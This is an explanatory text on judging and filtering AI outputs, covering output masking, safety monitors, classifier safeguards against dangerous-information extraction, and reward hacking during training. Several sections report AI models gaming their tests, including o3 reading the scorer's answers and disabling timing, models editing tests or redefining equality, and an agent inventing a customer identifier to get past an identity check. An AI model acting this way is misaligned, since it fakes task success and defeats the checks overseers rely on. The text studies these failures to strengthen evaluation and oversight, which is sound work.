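### When the labellers disagree

All these measurements depend on somebody's labels being correct. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents and the researcher did. The engineers' judgments about what was wrong overlapped with the agents' categories in only 74% of cases.

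Even a few labelling mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are right, the judge is perfect, and the labellers mislabel 2% of the right outputs and 2% of the wrong ones. They then label 296 outputs as right, of which 198 are actually wrong. The judge correctly rejects those 198, but they count as false rejections, so its measured false-rejection rate is 198/296, or 67%, when its real rate is zero.

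Automatic labels have the same problem. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. The researchers excluded these tasks, which would have made the original tests look worse than they were.

When labellers disagree because one of them made a careless mistake, they can usually settle it by looking at the case again. This doesn't work when they understand the case the same way and still disagree, for example about whether an hour of nausea is harm. A majority vote would give such a case a label, but the judge's measured error would then depend partly on who voted.

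Designers can instead report contested cases separately and calculate the error rate twice, first assuming the judge is right about them and then assuming it is wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that 300 cases are wrong, and the judge rejects all of them. Another 20 cases are contested, and the judge accepts 12. If those 12 are right, it has made no false acceptances. If they are wrong and the other 8 are right, it has accepted 12 of the 312 wrong cases in the sample, a false-acceptance rate of 3.8%. The designers can narrow this range only by deciding what they want in the contested cases, not by collecting more cases of the same kind.

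## Using the judge to block outputs

To mask an AI system's outputs, as Melo and colleagues propose, designers don't have to change the system or understand how it works.

### The masking construction

Let M be the system, J the judge, and g a rule that supplies a fallback output g(i) for each input i. The filter F combines them:

1. Run M on i to get an output o.
2. Run J on i and o.
3. If J returns True, return o.
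4. If J returns False, return g(i).

F satisfies J on every input, meaning that J(i, F(i)) is always True. For any input i, M halts with an output o, and J halts with a verdict on o. If the verdict is True, F returns o. If it is False, F returns g(i), and the designers chose g so that J(i, g(i)) = True.

The proof needs three facts:

- M halts on every input.
- J halts on every input and output.
- J accepts g(i) for every input i.

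A time limit can provide the first. If M has not finished after, say, a minute, F stops waiting and returns g(i). The proof depends on nothing else about M, so it covers a neural network of any size. Proving the same thing about M without a filter is much harder (see "Proving that a system always satisfies its judge").

Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its confidence that an image shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1, but nothing in the network ensures this. A filter can always keep it in that range, for example by replacing 1.3 with 1 and −0.2 with 0. The filtered number may still be 1 for a picture of a dog, because this judge checks only the range.

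The proof guarantees that J accepts every final output, but J can accept wrong answers. The judge in the previous section accepted 180 of 200 right answers and 40 of 800 wrong ones. As a filter, it would let those 220 answers through and replace the other 780, including 20 that were right. J would accept all 1,000 final outputs, but 40 of them would be wrong answers that reached the user.

### Finding a fallback

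If J accepts at least one output for every input, a program can always find a fallback by trying all possible outputs, shortest first, until J accepts one. But the search may take very long. Written as text, the sorted list 1,1,3,4,5 is nine bytes long. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ strings of nine bytes, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. The search may also reach a wrong output that J accepts before it reaches a good one. For example, a sorting judge that checks only the order would accept the first output tried, an empty list.

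Designers therefore usually write the fallback themselves. For a chatbot, it can be a fixed sentence such as "I can't help with that", as long as J accepts this sentence for every input. A judge that checks only safety probably will, but if J also rejects refusals of harmless requests, the designers will need a different fallback for those requests.

A system that ignores its input and returns the fallback every time also satisfies J. The proof therefore doesn't show that a filtered system is useful, so designers have to measure usefulness separately. They can count how often the filter replaces an acceptable output, or compare how many tasks users complete with the filter on and off.

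### When the fallback comes too late

Unlike a chatbot, which can refuse at any point in a conversation, a moving car can't always stop in time. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at up to 4 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 m to stop. Suppose its judge accepts every command until a standing obstacle is 50 m away. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 22 m/s, because stopping within 50 m would take 9 m/s². No available command prevents the crash, so the judge has to reject them all. It should have rejected "carry on" before the car came within 112.5 m of the obstacle.

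*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI agents. A rule against collisions is little help once a collision is unavoidable, so a monitor needs to react earlier, for example when a car accelerates towards a busy junction without enough room to brake.

To avoid the problem, the judge must accept only commands that leave a fallback available. Let S again be the set of safe states, W the set of disturbances, and f(x, o, w) the state that follows from command o in state x under disturbance w. We define R as the largest set of states within S that has this property:

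for every x in R, there is a command o such that f(x, o, w) is in R for every w in W

The judge then accepts a command in state x only if f(x, o, w) is in R for every w. If the system starts in R, the judge can accept at least one command. Every accepted command keeps the system in R, so the judge can accept at least one command at every later step too.

If there are finitely many states and commands, a program can compute R. It starts with S and deletes every state where no command is guaranteed to lead to a state in the set. These deletions may leave other states without such a command, so the program repeats this step until there is nothing more to delete.

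For the car, R contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/8, where v is the speed in m/s. Suppose the judge decides every 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 30 m/s:

| Distance to the obstacle | Carry on at 30 m/s | Brake at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | True | True |
| 114 m | False | True |
| 50 m | False | False |

At 114 m the car could still stop, but after another 0.1 seconds at full speed it would be 111 m away and would no longer be able to stop. A car that starts in R never reaches the last row at that speed. The safe following distance in "Judging sensor readings and actuator commands" applies the same idea to a moving obstacle.

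If the judge receives only a sensor reading, a single command has to work for every state that fits the reading, which makes R smaller. The fallback may also need to be a whole plan. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback is to fly to a runway within range, and fewer runways remain in range as it burns fuel.

### Shielding and the Simplex architecture

This design has two established versions. One, shielding, comes from reinforcement learning. The designers supply a finite model of the environment and a safety rule, often in temporal logic, and a program uses them to compute R in advance. While the agent runs, the shield either limits it to actions that stay in R or replaces any action that would leave R.

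The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. This set is easier to calculate than R because it involves only one way of responding, but it may be smaller. For example, if the simple controller can only brake, it will take over at 112.5 m even when the next lane is empty and the car could steer round the obstacle.

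Both designs rely on a model of what commands do. Nobody has a formula like v²/8 for a household robot, so Wang and colleagues estimate the risk from recorded runs. One of their rules is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They describe each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and count how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the same starting state, so the model gives that change a probability of 17%. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

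Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the run or told the agent about the risk and asked it to reconsider:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
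| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour, but at least 87% of runs then ended safely with the task unfinished. This is a milder form of the "always return the fallback" problem. Asking the agent to reconsider kept most of the usefulness, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping did.

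Dantas and colleagues cite this study in their survey for a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions. That figure is the drop from 40.6% to 14.1%, which came from asking the agent to reconsider rather than from blocking. The survey also reports a completion rate of 80.4%, but this is relative to the agent's 59.4% completion rate without a monitor.

The threshold mattered as much in simulated driving. At 0.3, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe runs that Wang and colleagues tried. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The researchers learned each model from only 30 runs, fewer than their analysis requires for a formal guarantee.

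### Agents that run in a loop

A filter around a language model checks one output at a time. An agent calls the model repeatedly, carrying out each output and feeding the result back in. Melo and colleagues point out that the guarantee for the model doesn't extend to the agent. The agent may never finish, and even if J accepts every step, it hasn't been applied to the run as a whole.

They illustrate this with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and can't make it stop. A judge that evaluates one action at a time might accept "fetch another bucket" every time, because fetching a bucket is what the apprentice asked for. Giving the judge the water level as context would help, but once the cauldron overflows, the level no longer shows how much water the broom has brought.

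Some methods for improving a model's reasoning deliberately add more repetition. Melo and colleagues describe one that stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that it continues.

A step counter guarantees that an agent halts, provided that each step halts. If the surrounding program allows at most 100 steps, the agent stops by then, whatever the model outputs. Melo and colleagues add that no later input should be able to restart the agent. They allow more than one final state but keep the set small, perhaps about 32, so that specialists can examine each one.

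Halting an agent when its counter runs out can be unsafe. If the agent has taken money from one account but hasn't yet paid it into another, the money is missing. If it is driving a car at 30 m/s, the car still needs 112.5 m to stop. The designers therefore need an acceptable way to stop from every state the agent can reach, which is the same condition that defines R. They also have to prevent the agent from evading the limit by starting a copy of itself with a new counter.

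### A penalty for taking too long

Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility for stopping in state s at time t is:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

In this formula, R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, not the set of states defined earlier, and C(t) is a cost. The paper requires C to keep increasing and, after some time T, to exceed the reward for every state. It says these two conditions guarantee halting, but they are not enough.

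Suppose an agent is writing a report, and each new draft is slightly better than the last. After t drafts the reward is 1 − 1/t, and the cost is 2 − 1/(2t):

| Drafts | Reward | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.95 | −1.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.995 | −1.005 |

The cost always increases and is always greater than any possible reward, so both conditions hold. But writing another draft always raises the utility, so an agent that maximises utility will never stop. Although the conditions make the utility negative, the agent stops only if continuing costs more than it gains.

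Melo and colleagues suggest an exponential cost, αe^(βt), for practical use. This does solve the problem if the rewards have an upper and a lower limit. The cost of one more step eventually exceeds the difference between the best and worst rewards, and from then on stopping is always better.

Even so, the penalty makes stopping the best choice only for an agent that maximises this utility. A trained system may have learned to pursue something else, like the agent that went to red objects instead of doors. The step counter works in either case because it is part of the program that calls the model. A penalty can still help by encouraging the agent to finish before the counter cuts it off.

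### Classifiers as filters

Companies already use masking for chatbots, with trained classifiers as judges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to stop people from extracting dangerous information, mainly about weapons. The designers write a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it.

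Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that the earlier classifier for answers could miss harmful content because some answers look harmless without the request. The judge needed to take both the request and the answer, J(i, o), rather than the answer alone, J(o). With a classifier that received both, testers found about 9 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts, down from about 19, although the lower figure is based on only two vulnerabilities.

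This classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with two changes. First, a less demanding classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Second, the initial classifier applies a simple formula to numbers that the language model already computed while writing its answer, so it adds very little work.

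| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic refused or flagged | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23% on top of the model's own | over 40 times less than the single classifier |

The two compute figures have different baselines. If the single classifier uses 1.5 times as much compute as the earlier pair, the successor uses about 1/27 as much as that pair. The 0.05% comes from a trial in which the successor ran on real traffic without blocking anything. At most one exchange in 2,000 can therefore have been a false rejection, but the trial didn't measure false acceptances. To look for those, testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the filter. None found a single method that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. All these figures are Anthropic's own.

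An average over all traffic can also hide a high false-rejection rate for one group of users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Staff later rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. The model still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

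The fallback in this case is an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer can list up to three other models, which the service tries in order until one answers. If they all decline, the user receives a refusal, which is always available. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model according to its capabilities, so a request that one model's classifier blocks may be acceptable for another. The judge's context therefore includes which model is answering.

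The guide also describes a case that the masking proof doesn't cover. When an answer appears on the screen as the model writes it, the classifier may block it halfway through. By then the user has already received the first half, which the guide advises developers to discard. To keep the guarantee, the filter would have to hold back the whole answer until J accepted it, which would make users wait longer.

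Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in some settings. This does not contradict the masking proof, which guarantees only that J accepts the final output, not that J is right. The result does not cover filters with access to the model's internal calculations, which the 2026 classifiers have.

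### Blocking an agent's actions

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a judge to customer-service agents. The agents handled simulated airline and retail customers, under rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The judge, a second copy of the agent's language model, checked each proposed action against the rules. If the judge rejected an action, the agent could revise it.

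Dantas and colleagues summarise the result as 94% of unsafe actions blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The 94% is for one model on the retail tasks. The low completion rate was not caused by blocking, as the rates with and without the check show:

| Model | Tasks | Safe and correct, no check | Safe and correct, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
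| GPT-OSS-20B | retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

These small models completed only 5% to 29% of the tasks, even if we ignore the safety rules. The check roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text they had to process, which is the "tax" in the paper's title, but it didn't make safe completion any rarer. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list among their main claims that "enforcement reduces" safe completion. They rate the certainty of that claim as Very Low because it comes from one study of one simulated setting, with no confidence intervals on the two headline figures. Very Low is the bottom of a four-point scale and means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the reported one. They give the same rating to the driving results of Wang and colleagues.

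The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one run without the check, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details and asked for another way to prove who they were. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The run counted as a success because the order ended up as the task required.

The check blocked 94% of unsafe actions but left almost no safe runs, probably because the two figures count different violations. A separate program that audited the finished runs looked for invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues note that a language model reading the text of an action has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose having an ordinary program check identifiers during the run and reject any that had not appeared in the results of an earlier step. They have not tested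 this.

The design also lacked a fallback. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went ahead anyway, so the masking proof doesn't apply. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. When Sah and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the overall success rate changed in only one setting, by 0.3 percentage points. More often, the agent received a rejection and then failed to find an acceptable way to finish the task.

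A filter that supplies a useful alternative may therefore do better than one that only rejects. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks the rules while the model is still writing an action and steers the model towards an action that complies. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and measured task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for full compliance as Very Low too, because it comes from two studies in narrow settings.

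## Training a system against the judge

Unlike filtering, training changes the system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the system makes many attempts at each task and the judge checks them. The training program then makes accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. Training therefore pushes the system toward whatever the judge accepts, including outputs the judge accepts by mistake.

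### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a coding system makes an honest attempt 999 times in 1,000, and the judge accepts 10% of these attempts, all correctly. The remaining output is an exploit, a program that makes every comparison in the tests come out as "equal". It solves nothing, but the judge always accepts it. In each round of training, we multiply the frequency of each approach by its acceptance rate and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

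| Rounds of training | Exploits | Outputs accepted | Outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The judge now accepts 99% of the system's outputs, up from 10%, which looks like an improvement if acceptance is the only measure. The judge's rules haven't changed, but its false-acceptance rate has risen from 0.1% to 99% because the system now produces different wrong outputs. Testing the judge on 300 random wrong outputs before training would have missed the exploit 72% of the time.

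The exploit dominates here because it works on every task, while an honest attempt usually fails. Suppose instead that the system practises a single problem, and the judge always accepts both the correct answer and the exploit. One round removes all the rejected outputs and leaves about 100 correct answers for every exploit, and further rounds don't change that ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the general rule that reweighting by reward never changes the ratio between two outputs that earn the same reward.

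Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a judge that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the judge accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other problems penalised that answer. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share after training averaged 16%, but ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. With larger training steps, the share still fell in the first case but rose by 60 percentage points in the second.

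### The definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. For a judge, let A(π) be the probability that it accepts the output of a system with policy π, and let C(π) be the probability that the output is right. The judge is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

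A(π) < A(π′) and C(π) > C(π′)

If the judge accepts even one wrong output, some change to the system would raise its acceptance rate and make it worse. Suppose policy π gives a right answer half the time and a wrong answer that the judge rejects otherwise, while policy π′ gives a right answer 40% of the time, the falsely accepted output 30% of the time and a rejected answer 30% of the time. Moving from π to π′ raises acceptance from 50% to 70% and lowers correctness from 50% to 40%.

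Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all imperfect rewards are hackable. If the system can adopt any policy, including random ones, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

Restricting the system to finitely many policies helps. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, raising this reward never makes the house dirtier overall. If it can also clean a room with 90% probability, the reward becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic with 90% probability earns more than cleaning only the kitchen with certainty, but cleans fewer rooms on average.

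A nearly right judge is therefore hackable, but training won't necessarily produce a system that exploits it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, in which reward hacking has occurred if the optimised system's true reward is lower than that of a base policy, such as typical human driving.

### Frontier models that exploit their tests

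METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, reported many exploits in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, but it wrote one that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and disabled the timing. METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench tasks, and they eventually appeared in every run of one RE-Bench task. One possible reason is that the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. METR's tests gave the models no reward, so METR treats the exploits as evidence of what the models had learned in training.

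Deciding what counts as an exploit usually takes human review. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that review by altering programming tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a function that should return 2 according to the task must return 3 to pass the test. The researchers told the models to follow the written task, so any solution that passed the tests had to violate that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks based on SWE-bench, but 2.9% of a set of shorter, single-file problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or redefined what "equal" meant.

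Exploits can also make a system's abilities hard to measure. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

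| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts them as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

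In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that a model which learned to exploit tests in real coding environments became misaligned more broadly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows two of that study's methods for exposing a model to exploits: describing them in its instructions, and training it beforehand on synthetic documents about the test environment. A model that benefits from weak tests without cheating may not change in the same way. Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that an honest but faulty program lacks the element of cheating behind Anthropic's result, but didn't test this explanation.

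### When training amplifies the judge's errors

The behaviour of finished models is only indirect evidence about training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The judge checked only whether the output labelled the given examples correctly. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including GPT-5, often listed each train's label instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o and other models without this training didn't, but they also differ from the RLVR models in other ways.

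Controlled experiments isolate the effect of training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence by following given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was common from the start because the researchers had included it in 30% of the model's earlier training examples.

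Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found that the same kind of judge error can have very different effects. They trained models to add and subtract decimals with a judge that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and progress stalled because nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", the models wrote code and made up its result without running it, so the success rate fell almost to zero. This collapse could happen even if the false-acceptance rate was very low at the start.

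Zhang got a more reassuring result after training three small models on the same programming tasks with two different judges. One judge used the original tests, about three per task, which are known to accept some wrong programs. The other used about 105 different tests per task. In the main experiment, the model trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks after 400 steps than the one trained with the original tests. The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs.

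Li and colleagues suggest that these results differ because some exploits work on more tasks than others. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment accepted a different mistake on each task, so learning one mistake didn't help with the next. Copying the hint or writing "python" worked every time. This explanation fits the multiplication experiment, but Li and colleagues haven't tested it on large language models. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

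### Why checkable answers have worked

Training on checkable answers has produced large gains in mathematics and code. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this method can produce a frontier-level model at relatively low cost. In their experiments, training Qwen3 8B against unit tests raised its average score on new programming problems from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900.

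Some of that gain may not reflect better programming. The score penalizes answers in the wrong format, and the problems come from the same benchmark as Zhang's, where the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang also cites work in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the system learned anything from the judge's verdicts. Still, such effects are unlikely to explain a 41-point rise.

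Several features of these judges help:

- **The answer leaves little room for exploits.** Answers to the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so a judge can compare them exactly and a random guess rarely passes.
- **No single answer works everywhere.** A system can't learn to output 042 for every problem.
- **The system sometimes succeeds before training.** If the judge rejected every attempt, training would have nothing to reinforce.
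- **Many of the errors are false rejections.** For example, a judge that compares strings rejects 13/2 when the stored answer is 6.5.

False rejections are less damaging because the system can often avoid them. Egashira and colleagues used a judge that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models trained with it stopped using the format and eventually did almost as well as models trained with a perfect judge.

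Random errors also do little damage. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, it still accepts 80% of right outputs and only 20% of wrong ones, so training favours the right ones. Plesner and colleagues tested this by reversing all of a problem's test results with a fixed probability each time the problem came up. At 20%, performance stayed within one percentage point of that achieved without errors, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be nearly three points. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

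These results don't show that any judge with 80% accuracy is good enough. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The peak score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made.

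### A second judge kept out of training

Designers can detect reward hacking by checking some accepted outputs with a stricter judge or a human reviewer. In the table at the start of this section, half the accepted outputs are exploits after two rounds. A random sample of ten accepted outputs would then contain at least one exploit 99.9% of the time, while the judge still accepts only 18% of all outputs.

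The training record of prompts, outputs and rewards can't replace this check. Moya and colleagues compare a case where every accepted output is right with one where some are wrong. The judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the record is the same too, and no program given only this record can distinguish them.

Moya and colleagues then used extra labels to correct the training itself. The digit-replacing model reached 97.2% correctness, instead of 2.2%, with a label for every accepted output, and 95.2% with labels for a random quarter of those outputs. The labels were always right, which is easy to ensure when the task is replacing digits but not when it is judging whether advice is harmful.

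Once the second judge affects training, the system can learn to exploit it too. METR warns that penalising the exploits a monitor detects may teach a model to hide them. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on those based on SWE-bench. If a monitor rejected exploits at the SWE-bench rate in our example, 35% to 58% of them would still pass, compared with 10% of honest attempts, so exploits would still come to dominate, but more slowly. Designers therefore need some labels that never influence training.

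### Tests that the system cannot see or edit

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. The drop in cheating partly follows from the benchmark's design, because a model is unlikely to pass a test that contradicts the task if it can't see the test. Making the tests read-only restored the lost performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that recognised particular tests.

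Hiding the test file isn't always enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other ways for a coding agent to pass without doing the work, such as finding the original human fix online or in the project's stored history.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its judge rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. It stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward, which is zero if any test fails to run. Some official tests are public, so the judge also uses altered versions with different expected outputs.

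These measures protect the judge from tampering, but they don't fill gaps in the tests.

### Repairing the judge

METR recommends fixing an exploited scorer instead of punishing the model. Which errors the designers fix can matter more than how many they fix. Li and colleagues made their multiplication judge accept one wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers on only one problem each. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. After training, real accuracy was 98.7% when the repair removed the shared answer and 90.9% when it removed the scattered ones. With larger training steps, the difference was 38 percentage points.

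Repairs to a judge can introduce new errors. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests to block known exploits, but 61.9% of these tests failed on the correct solution. A model judge classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests showed that only one was. Designers should therefore run every new test on both a correct solution and the exploit it is meant to block.

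Li and colleagues repaired their judge before training. Repairing a judge between training rounds lets designers see which exploits are spreading, but they need to act early. In our example, blocking the exploit after two rounds leaves 91 acceptable outputs in every 1,000. Waiting until after five rounds leaves only one, so the system has very little acceptable output to learn from.

### Changing the instructions

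Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scorer in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scorer in 14 of 20 runs.

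Zhong and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions. In their loosest prompt for the shorter problems, they told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, though it could not do both. In their strictest, they told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The rates may have fallen partly because the strict prompt resolved the contradiction in the loose one. On the tasks based on SWE-bench, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

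Letting the model give up in an acceptable way worked better there. When models could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models in all these experiments had already finished training. If the same option were available during training but the judge gave it no reward, training would make the model less likely to use it.

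## Proving that a system always satisfies its judge

Training can raise the share of outputs that a judge accepts, and a random sample can estimate that share, but neither can rule out a rejection on an untried input. To do that, the designers need a proof that covers every input. The ideal tool would be a verifier V, a program that takes the text of any system M and of a judge J, and returns True if J accepts M's output on every input and False otherwise. A verifier is sound if it returns True only for systems that pass this test, and complete if it returns True for all of them.

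### Why no verifier works for every system

Melo and colleagues show that no such verifier exists, with an argument much like Turing's about halting. Suppose V always halts with the right answer. J rejects at least one pair, say the output o⁻ for the input i⁻, and accepts at least one output for each input. We can then write a system M′ that does the following on any input i:

1. Run V on the text of M′ and of J.
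2. If V returns True and i is i⁻, output o⁻.
3. Otherwise, try possible outputs in turn until J accepts one, and output it.

If V returns True, M′ gives a rejected output on i⁻, so it does not always satisfy the judge. If V returns False, M′ gives an accepted output on every input, so it does always satisfy the judge. V is wrong in both cases. M′ needs its own text for the first step, which a programmer can arrange, for example by having M′ read its own code from memory.

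Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "satisfies J" or "outputs only even numbers". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which another program can easily check.

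### Systems that never answer

If a system runs forever on some input, J has no output to judge. The designers can count this as a failure, because J never accepts anything, or as a pass, because the system never gives a wrong output. No program can decide the question for every system under either rule, but the choice affects what a program can confirm:

| A system that never answers | Can a program confirm failures? | Can a program confirm passes? |
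|---|---|---|
| counts as passing | yes | no |
| counts as failing | no | no |

If giving no output counts as passing, a system can fail only by producing a wrong output. A program can find any such output by running the system on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, and so on, so that a run that never ends doesn't block the others.

However, no program can confirm every pass. Given any program T, we can build a system that runs T when it receives i⁻ and outputs o⁻ if T stops. On every other input, the system gives an accepted output. It passes exactly when T never stops, so a program that could confirm every pass could also confirm that T runs forever. By running that program alongside T, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

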